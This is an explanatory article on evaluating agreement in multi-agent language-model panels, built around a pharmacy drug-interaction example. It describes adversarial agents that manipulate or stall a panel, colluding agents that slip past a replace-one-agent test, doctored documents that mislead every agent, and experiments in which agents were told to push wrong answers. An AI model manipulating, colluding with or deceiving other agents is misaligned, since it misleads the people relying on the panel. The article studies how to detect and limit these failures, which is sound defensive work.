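On live questions, a developer can't measure the change in accuracy because they don't know the right answer, and they can't measure the change in agreement because they don't know which agent is the adversary.

A developer could calculate the change in agreement with each agent to find the one that the others move towards, but an agent that has the right answer and explains it well produces the same pattern as a manipulative one. Suppose the pharmacy's five agents must decide whether the patient on warfarin may take ibuprofen. Four answer "yes" and the fifth answers "no". After the discussion, all five answer "no". The other agents' agreement with the fifth has risen from 0% to 100%, and the panel has avoided a dangerous mistake. The figures would be identical if the four had begun with "no" and the fifth had persuaded them to answer "yes".

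The developer can still observe several things that narrow down the possibilities.

The log of each round records which agents changed their answers and which already held the new answer. When an agent joins a majority, conformity is enough to explain the change. A lone agent wins over everyone else less often, so the developer might have a person review those discussions first. An agent that often wins others over and never changes its own answer also deserves a closer look. Past results on questions with known answers can show whether such an agent is usually right, but an adversary that misleads the panel only on selected questions would also have a good record.

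A change of answer is easier to trust if it followed new evidence that somebody outside the panel can check, such as a calculation, a document or a program's output. The pharmacy could require the fifth agent to cite an entry in the interaction table, then have ordinary software look it up, since an adversary can invent a citation.

An agent's explanation for changing its mind is weaker evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) made agents answer just after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer during a debate, this immediate answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The gap was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 52.4% and 35.4%. In many debates, then, the agent had in effect settled on the new answer before it wrote the argument for it. The change may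 still have been justified, since the agent had already read the others' arguments, but its explanation doesn't show what changed its answer.

Batra and colleagues also found that a stated track record swayed agents more than a professional title did. If a system shows agents one another's track records, the developer should calculate those records from the logs rather than let agents describe their own.

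To test whether the panel's answer depends on one agent, the developer can repeat the discussion with that agent replaced. Replacing the agent is better than removing it, because a panel of four can tie. The developer also needs repeats with the original panel, since answers vary from run to run. Suppose the pharmacy's panel changes its final answer in two of 20 repeats with the original agents, but in 15 of 20 with agent 4 replaced. The answer then depends on agent 4, and a pharmacist should read what it wrote.

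The test measures influence, so it can't distinguish an expert from an adversary. It can also miss colluding agents, because when the developer replaces one, its partner still argues for the same answer. Testing every pair in a panel of five takes ten sets of repeats instead of five. If the problem is a doctored web page that all the agents read, replacing any one of them won't change the answer.

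### Unanimity that is too good to be true

When the same cause affects every agent at once, no agent dissents or changes its answer suspiciously between rounds. The only visible sign may be that the agents agree more than they should.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out when unanimous evidence should lower confidence. One of their examples is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the person they saw committing a crime. Based on published experiments, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13%. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out from the others, and that witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

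If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. Further witnesses who agree lower it, and with ten it is about 59%. Ten witnesses with imperfect memories would rarely all pick the same person in a fair identity parade, even if that person were guilty, but they quite often would in a biased one. When all ten agree, bias is therefore the more likely explanation, and a biased parade gives no information about guilt.

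Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and if all of them voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. Their model supports the rule, although they note that the exact figures don't apply because the judges talked to each other. They recommend that a decision rule have an upper threshold for agreement as well as a lower one when a hidden fault could affect all the evidence.

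The same calculation works for agents. Suppose a common cause, such as a doctored document, makes every agent wrong on a share c of yes/no questions. On the rest, n agents are independent and each is right with probability p. Then:

- probability of a unanimous right answer = (1 − c) × pⁿ
- probability of a unanimous wrong answer = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

With c = 2% and p = 70%, the results are:

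| Agents | Unanimous | Unanimous answer is right | Unanimous answers due to the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.3% | 88% | 5% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 88% | 11% |
| 9 | 6.0% | 66% | 34% |
| 15 | 2.5% | 19% | 81% |

Fifteen independent agents that are each right 70% of the time all give the right answer on only about 0.5% of questions, while the common cause makes all of them wrong on 2%. Unanimity among five agents is still fairly good evidence that their answer is right, but among fifteen it is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. With still more agents, confidence in a unanimous answer falls towards zero, because the common cause always produces the wrong answer, whereas in the identity parade it falls only towards 50%, because a biased parade favours neither guilt nor innocence.

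If the cause always misleads every agent, a single dissenter rules it out, and a 14–1 majority is almost certainly right. In a real system, the cause would not be so consistent. If it misleads each agent with a probability of 95%, a unanimous answer from fifteen agents is right 33% of the time, a 14–1 majority 80% and a 13–2 majority 97%. An upper threshold set at exactly 100% agreement would therefore miss some of the suspicious cases.

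The test depends on complete agreement being rare in normal operation, which it isn't when agents' errors are correlated. If we add the same 2% common cause to the earlier model, in which difficulty varies between questions, fifteen agents with the same average accuracy but an error correlation of 0.4 are unanimous on about 30% of questions, mostly because many questions are easy for all of them. The common cause accounts for only about one in fifteen of their unanimous answers, and 85% of all their unanimous answers are right. With five agents the figure is 81%, so unanimity is slightly more reliable with fifteen.

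Real panels resemble this second case much more than the first, so a unanimous vote is seldom suspicious by itself. A change in how often the panel is unanimous may be more informative. If the pharmacy's agents normally split on a third of the questions about drug interactions and then agree on all of them for a week, someone should check the documents they retrieved. An update that made the models better, or merely more alike, could also make them agree more often.

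### Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Computer scientists have studied agreement among unreliable machines since about 1980. They call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending false messages. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

The central result says that N agents, B of them Byzantine, can be certain of reaching agreement only if:

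N ≥ 3B + 1

Three agents are too few to tolerate one liar. Suppose agent C tells A "yes", and B reports that C told it "no". Either B is lying about what C said, or C sent them different messages, and A cannot tell which. With a fourth agent, A can compare three accounts and take the majority. By this rule, the pharmacy's five agents can tolerate one Byzantine member, and the pharmacy would need seven agents to tolerate two.

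The result shows only that a suitable procedure exists, and language-model agents that just talk to each other may not follow one. It also guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same answer. If they all share a misconception, they can satisfy every condition and agree on something false.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of those numbers. No number was better than any other. With no Byzantine agents, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for groups using the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for those using the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some members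 might be malicious, when none were, reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. The group succeeded less often, almost always because it ran out of time rather than because it stopped on an invalid result. An attack on a panel can therefore show up as a failure to agree, which a developer who watches only for suspicious agreement would miss. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether attackers can make a panel agree on a false answer, because its Byzantine agents aimed to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. The study also tested only one type of attacker and one family of models.

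Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model. Under the classical condition, fifteen honest agents should tolerate up to seven Byzantine ones, but these groups often failed with two. Their success rate with two ranged from 0% to 80% across sets of ten runs, so the individual figures are unreliable, though the groups clearly failed well below the classical limit.

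They then borrowed a filter from the classical theory. Before each honest agent saw the others' numbers, the system removed the B highest and the B lowest. If five agents propose that a patient's next blood test should be in 3, 3, 4, 5 and 30 days, and B is 1, the filter leaves 3, 4 and 5. Nearly every group agreed when the filter was used. The filter also worked when it allowed for six Byzantine agents but the group had none, two or four, which is useful because a developer rarely knows the exact number. All ten runs succeeded in each of those cases, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

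The filter removes only extreme values, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that it may fail against an adversary whose proposals look ordinary. It also works only on answers that can be ordered. The names of five painkillers, for example, have no highest or lowest value to remove. On a yes/no question, removing equal numbers of yes and no answers doesn't change the majority.

### When the faulty agents are the majority

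*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no voting rule can protect a panel against both a corrupted minority and a corrupted majority if the rule uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three of five agents say "yes" and two say "no". The two may be corrupted and giving a false "no", or the three may be corrupted and giving a false "yes". The votes are the same in both cases, so any rule that is usually right in the first case must usually be wrong in the second.

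In the paper's experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, five agents took a test of tracking objects as people swap them. Their majority vote was right 93.0% of the time when two agents were instructed to favour the same wrong answer, but only 0.8% of the time when three were. Other models followed the instructions less consistently, and Qwen3-30B still reached 54.4% on the same test with three such agents.

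To do better, a system has to use the agents' reasoning as well as their answers. Ordinary debate was on average 4.0 points more accurate than a vote when most agents were corrupted, but 5.2 points less accurate when a minority were. *The Consensus Trap* proposes having the agents take turns writing a single response, so that an honest agent can correct a mistake before the others build on it. The system produces five responses this way and takes the most common answer. This method was on average 25.1 points more accurate than an ordinary vote when most agents were corrupted, but made almost no difference when a minority were.

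Some individual results were much worse than those averages. With two of five agents corrupted, the method lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by 17 points on one mathematics test and 13 on another. All the tests had answers that an agent could check by reasoning. An honest agent may find it harder to correct the others when the question depends on a fact that none of them can look up. Agreement among the five final responses is also weaker evidence than agreement among five first-round answers, because every agent helped to write every final response.

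### Why copies of one model can all fail together

The condition N ≥ 3B + 1 is useful only if the developer can name a realistic limit on B. Engineers usually justify such a limit by arguing that machines fail independently. If each of five agents independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that two or more are compromised is 2.3%. Seven agents can tolerate two faults, and the chance of three or more drops to 0.4%.

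Copies of one model with the same prompt and documents tend to fail together, so usually either none or all of them are faulty. The panel exceeds its limit on faulty agents 5% of the time, whether it has five, seven or 100 members.

Counting the things that could fail makes more sense than counting the agents. Suppose the pharmacy's five agents run on four base models, so two agents share one. An attack that works on the shared model produces two faulty agents at once, which is more than a panel of five can tolerate. If all five agents search the same database, a false entry can mislead all of them, even if their models differ. The pharmacy could treat a fault in one source as a fault in one agent only if the agents relied on separate sources.

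## Testing a unanimous answer and deciding whether to accept it

Since the votes can't separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones, a developer has to test the answers another way, such as by examining the agents' reasons, gathering fresh evidence, or running a check that doesn't depend on a language model. Every such test misses some wrong answers, so the developer also has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

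Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 extra answers per question from each of four small models and scored each question by how much the answers differed in meaning. The score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 when the model repeated the same wrong answer every time. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a wrong answer that never varies looks more trustworthy than a right answer that sometimes does. On science questions,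 larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones.

### Eight identical wrong answers

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tried to catch such errors in a medical question-answering system. The system draws eight answers, each with written reasons, from one model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as all eight answers match.

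| Test | Unanimous in the first round | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous first-round answers were wrong. Answers that took longer to settle were wrong more often, with an error rate of 58.2% in the fourth round. Hard questions naturally take more rounds, but the prompt may also have contributed to the errors. From the second round on, it included an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to telling the model to converge.

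Models newer and larger than Qwen3-8B have the same problem. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* tested six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,700 graduate-level and legal exam questions. When a model chose the same option in all eight presentations of a question, that answer was wrong 17.8–21.5% of the time, depending on the model. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more reasoning.

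### Do the reasons support one another?

Wang and colleagues expected a model that knows the answer to cite the same medical mechanism in all eight explanations, and a model repeating a misconception to invent a new justification each time. They tested this in three steps:

1. Extract the conclusion of each explanation, meaning up to three of its last five sentences that contain words such as "therefore" or "most likely".
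2. For every pair of conclusions, have another model estimate the probability that one follows from the other, in both directions.
3. Keep the smaller of the two probabilities and average it over all 28 pairs.

If conclusion A implies B with probability 0.9 but B implies A with probability only 0.2, the pair scores 0.2. A high average means the conclusions support one another.

Among unanimous answers, this score did only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the MMLU-Pro questions. One likely cause is that the extracted sentences often restate the chosen option, as in the example Wang and colleagues print, so the test compares little of the reasoning.

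Agents can also share wrong reasons. In one MedQA question, a patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke develops pneumonia. All eight samples answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals, and gave that as their reason. Their explanations were consistent because they all left out the hospital stay, which pointed to *Staphylococcus aureus*.

### Does the answer survive counter-evidence?

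The other test looks for evidence against the agreed answer. The model writes two to four search queries meant to challenge it, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. Eight new samples then read the documents and answer again. They are prompted to act as a devil's advocate and re-examine the answer, but to change it only if the evidence warrants it. If the new majority answer differs from the original, the answer has flipped.

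In the pneumonia case, the model searched for common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. After it read the results, all eight of its sampled answers changed to the correct bacterium.

Across MedQA, the MMLU-Pro questions and MedMCQA, 14.0–26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right ones. On MedQA, Wang and colleagues also varied the instruction and the documents to find what caused the flips.

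| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Devil's advocate | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Devil's advocate | None | 0% | 0% |

The devil's-advocate instruction alone flipped no answers, so the content of the documents must have caused most of the flips. Asking the agents to reconsider without giving them new documents would have been useless here.

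The test still misses most errors. On MedQA, it flipped 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. About a third of the flipped answers were wrong, so they deserve review. If the system sends those 41 to a clinician, 705 answers remain, of which 86 are wrong. The error rate falls from 13.4% to 12.2%, so an answer that survives the test is only slightly safer than before.

The flip rates also depend on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, 54.2% of wrong answers flipped, but so did up to 28.3% of right ones. A developer therefore can't rely on the rates for Qwen and has to measure the flip rates of the panel in use.

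A developer can use the share of the eight samples that keep the original answer, rather than only whether the answer flips. Among unanimous MedQA answers, this share had an AUROC of 0.642, and combining it with the score for the reasons raised the figure to 0.685. The average probability that the model gave to its own text did almost as well as that combination, at 0.680, and using all three gave 0.730. A developer with access to these probabilities might try them first, because the counter-evidence test took a median of 114 seconds per question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer.

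The paper's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.696, covers all the MedQA questions, including those on which the samples disagreed at first. It comes from a score that combines 34 features of how the vote developed, such as how long a minority kept disagreeing and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. The final agreement level had an AUROC of only 0.512, because the system keeps going until the samples agree. But first-round agreement alone reached 0.677, so a developer can get most of the improvement over final agreement by saving the first-round answers.

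### A guaranteed limit on errors

Wang and colleagues used the combined score for unanimous answers, the one with an AUROC of 0.685, to decide which answers to accept and which to pass to a clinician. They wanted to limit the selective risk, which is the error rate among the accepted answers, and chose a threshold with a method called Learn-then-Test:

1. Score a set of labelled questions and consider 20 thresholds, which accept the top 5% of answers, the top 10%, and so on up to all of them.
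2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true selective risk were exactly at the limit.
4. Of the thresholds for which this probability is small enough, use the one that accepts the most answers.

The more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Wang and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of any such mistake and divided it equally among 40 tests, 20 for answers that were unanimous at once and 20 for those that became unanimous later. Each threshold therefore has to pass at a significance level of 0.125%. Suppose the limit on the error rate is 15% and a threshold accepts 200 labelled answers. A system exactly at the limit would make 30 errors on average, but the threshold passes only if the system makes 15 or fewer.

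The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score only makes the rule accept fewer answers. But the guarantee requires the live questions to come from the same population as the labelled ones.

With a limit of 15%, the rule accepted 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. This limit guarantees little, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong and a system that accepted every one would already meet it. The rule rejected almost half because a few hundred labelled answers are too few to show that the error rate is below 15%. Roughly 4,500 would be enough for it to accept every unanimous answer. Two results fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues increased the labelled set to 875 questions, the accepted share rose to 89.2%. With the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, whose unanimous answers were wrong 6.2% of the time,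 the rule accepted 99.7%.

The fall from 13.4% to 9.0% is therefore more informative than the guarantee. Only the larger labelled set allowed a stricter limit of 10%. With that limit, the rule accepted just 21.9% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those accepted were wrong.

A limit can also hold for the whole set but fail for part of it. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, though that figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions.

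### Agents that agree for different reasons

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), by two of the same researchers, examines the reasoning of agents that agree. In one example, three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One claims that the drug stimulates beta-1 receptors in the heart, another that it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Only the second explanation is right, so a doctor who relied on either of the others could make a mistake with another patient.

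CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment) compares the explanations of agents that voted for the winning answer. It splits each explanation into steps and matches every step to the most similar step in the other agent's explanation. A pair of steps scores −1 if a language model trained to detect contradictions finds one, and otherwise is scored by similarity in meaning. CARA averages the scores of the best matches in both directions, then averages the results over all pairs of agents.

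Wang and Yang applied it to three copies of Qwen2.5-72B before and after one round of debate. On 500 MedQA questions, the share of best-matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4% to 3.5%, but average similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787. On 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% and similarity from 0.801 to 0.769. They call this combination the consistency illusion, because the agents contradict each other less while their reasoning becomes less similar.

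The drop in contradictions may not be real. After the debate, 15.2% of the MedQA questions had no majority answer and were excluded from the calculation, compared with 0.4% before. If all of them counted as fully contradictory, debating agents would contradict each other more than agents that never communicated. The formula also counts a step as a contradiction only if it contradicts every step of the other explanation, which is more likely when that explanation is short. The drop in similarity is better supported on MedThink-Bench than on MedQA, where the overall CARA score did not differ significantly from that of agents that voted without debating.

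Wang and Yang then required each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact and to say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. Under these rules, debate raised similarity on MedThink-Bench from 0.836 to 0.914. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary debate on both tests, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agents' reasons had become more alike without a gain in accuracy, so a high CARA score isn't a reason to accept an answer.

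The required format may still help a human reviewer. Wang and Yang examined the 50 right answers with the lowest CARA scores on each test. With ordinary debate, the explanations showed that one or two of the 50 rested on conflicting facts. With the required format, the number rose to 12 on MedQA and 15 on MedThink-Bench, probably because vague wording can't obscure a conflict when agents have to name their facts. But CARA is a rough guide to where such problems lie, since its scores correlated at only 0.26 with the ratings of three medically trained people.

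### Using a second model as an auditor

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' explanations to find the right answer. Its system, AgentAuditor, merges matching steps from different agents into a tree that branches wherever their reasoning splits. At each split, an auditor model sees the shared steps before it and the next few steps on every branch, then picks the branch with the best support. In an arithmetic problem about pizza, the auditor rejected one branch that mixed up the quantities for two pizza sizes and another that counted a person who wasn't in the question.

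AgentAuditor was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four debate and collaboration systems and four tests. The largest gains came where most agents were wrong but at least one was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it recovered the right answer in 65.35% of those cases and kept it in 97.28% of the cases where the majority was right. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on similar problems with known answers, so part of the gain may come from that training.

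AgentAuditor can't correct a unanimous answer, because it chooses among branches and every branch leads to the same answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can do little when all agents follow the same wrong reasoning. The pharmacy could use it to settle split votes but would need another method for unanimous ones.

A second model can help test a unanimous answer if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of those questions. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. They combined it with a similar classifier for the first model. On science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The method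 needs labelled training questions and access to both models' internal activity, which commercial services rarely provide.

### Checks outside the models

All these tests rely on a language model's judgement at some point. In the counter-evidence test, the model chooses the search terms and then decides whether the documents should change its answer, so it can make the same mistake at both stages.

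Programming and mathematics offer checks without this weakness. If five agents write the same faulty function, a test will fail on any input that triggers the fault, however many agents approve of the function. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. But tests may omit the input that matters, and a valid proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one intended. A model that writes both the program and its tests may build the same misunderstanding into both.

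For other facts, software can read the record that settles the question. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) compares two ways of updating an operational record, such as one showing whether a warehouse has dispatched an order. In one, a model sees three earlier reports, any of which may be out of date, and chooses a value. In the other, software reads the source and records its value without asking a model to approve it. The true value in each case is random, so discussing the reports could not reveal it.

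Most professional work has no single record or test that covers the whole output. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. They then had a second copy of the model look for ways the agreed values could be wrong and check them against the source files. In their example, every attempt reports a company's revenue in dollars, and the checker finds that the accounts are in euros.

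The complete method, which also resolves disputed values and corrects the final document, raised Opus's average score on five tests by 6.4 points over a single attempt. A checker with the same files but no guidance on what to look for improved the choice among attempts only about half as much. To catch an error that the attempts agree on, a checker has to look for it, so Zhang and colleagues supply a list of common failures.

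The pharmacy can combine these approaches. For the warfarin question, the interaction table is quicker and more reliable than another round of opinions. Questions the table doesn't cover, such as whether a patient's symptoms could be a side effect, still need counter-evidence or a pharmacist.

### A worked decision

Suppose the pharmacy tests its panel on 1,000 labelled questions. The agents are unanimous on 520 and wrong on 40 of those, an error rate of 7.7%. The pharmacy then runs a counter-evidence test that flips 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones.

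| | Right | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers | 480 | 40 | 520 | 7.7% |
| Flipped, sent to a pharmacist | 19 | 8 | 27 | 30% |
| Not flipped | 461 | 32 | 493 | 6.5% |

Whether 6.5% is acceptable depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let a review cost 5 and an accepted error 200, in any unit, and suppose that the pharmacist always finds the right answer. Accepting an answer with error probability r costs 200r on average, so it is cheaper than a review only if:

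r < 5/200 = 2.5%

At 6.5%, the remaining answers are well above the limit, and the pharmacy should have all of them reviewed. The totals for the 520 unanimous answers, leaving out the cost of running the test, show the same thing:

| Policy | Reviews | Errors accepted | Cost if an error costs 200 | Cost if an error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 | 40 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Review only flipped answers | 27 | 32 | 6,535 | 1,735 |
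| Review all | 520 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

If an accepted error cost only 50, the limit would rise to 10%, and reviewing just the flipped answers would be the cheapest policy. Whether the same test on the same panel is good enough can therefore depend on how much an accepted error costs in a given use.

To get below 2.5% with the higher cost, the test would have to catch at least 29 of the 40 wrong answers, or 73%, while flipping only 4% of the right ones. The test by Wang and colleagues caught at most 26.5% with Qwen. The pharmacy might come closer for drug interactions with the lookup table.

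Averages can also hide groups of answers that the pharmacy could safely accept. If the 32 errors all concern children's doses, the pharmacy could send all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist and accept the other answers. It would have to confirm the pattern on new questions, because if it divides the data in enough ways, some groups will look safe by chance.

### How many labelled answers a low error rate needs

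A panel that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n accepted answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a developer checks 300 accepted answers and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. With 30 answers, the bound is almost 10%, so a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of a low error rate. The table shows how many accepted answers a developer has to check to claim that the error rate is no higher than a given limit, depending on the number of errors found.

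| Claimed limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | 188 | 250 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

A panel whose true error rate is well below the limit can still fail the test by chance. If its true rate is 1%, it will make more than two errors in 250 answers almost half the time, and the test will then fail to show that the rate is below 2.5%. A developer should therefore plan a test larger than the minimum.

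The table counts accepted answers only. For every 1,000 questions, 493 of the pharmacy panel's answers remain after the counter-evidence test, so the developer needs about 600 labelled questions to check 300 accepted answers. The table's figures also hold only if the developer fixed the acceptance rule beforehand. If the developer instead chooses from 40 candidate thresholds, as in the medical study, the number of error-free answers needed for a 2.5% limit rises from 119 to 265.

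At such low error rates, the labels have to be very accurate, because a 1% error rate in the answer key is as large as the error rate the developer is trying to measure. An expert should read every accepted answer marked wrong and a sample of those marked right. Some answers marked wrong may be correct, since even Liu's shared-error floor for GPQA included right answers in a different format.

A panel that met its error limit in testing can exceed it later if a larger share of the questions are difficult. Suppose 1% of the accepted answers to routine questions are wrong, and 15% of the accepted answers to difficult ones. If a tenth of the accepted answers in the test concern difficult questions, the error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%, just under the pharmacy's limit. If that share rises to three-tenths after launch, the error rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 15% = 5.2%, although neither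 the panel nor the rule has changed. In the medical tests, the gap between licensing and expert-level questions was even wider.

The pharmacy should therefore have a pharmacist keep checking a random sample of accepted answers after launch. Such audits measure the error rate well but catch few of the errors. In a simplified experiment in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), random audits of 40% of the items reduced undetected errors only from 25% to 22%. Four automatic checkers with separate blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, reduced them to 14% but required four checks per question. If the audits show that the pharmacy's limit no longer holds, it would need better checks.

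### What to report beside an agreement figure

- **The panel:** the number of agents, their models and versions, what they share, and the number of effective votes if the developer has measured it.
- **The votes:** whether the figure comes from first-round answers or follows a discussion, and how the developer matched answers and counted blanks.
- **Errors among unanimous answers:** the raw counts, such as 40 wrong out of 520, with a confidence interval.
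- **The questions:** their source, difficulty and number of options, who checked the labels, and how they differ from live questions.
- **Any further test:** how many wrong and how many right answers it flagged.
- **The acceptance rule:** the share of answers it accepts, the selective risk, the error rate without the rule, and the costs behind the limit.
- **Changes since launch:** the latest audit results, and any unexplained rise in how often the panel is unanimous.
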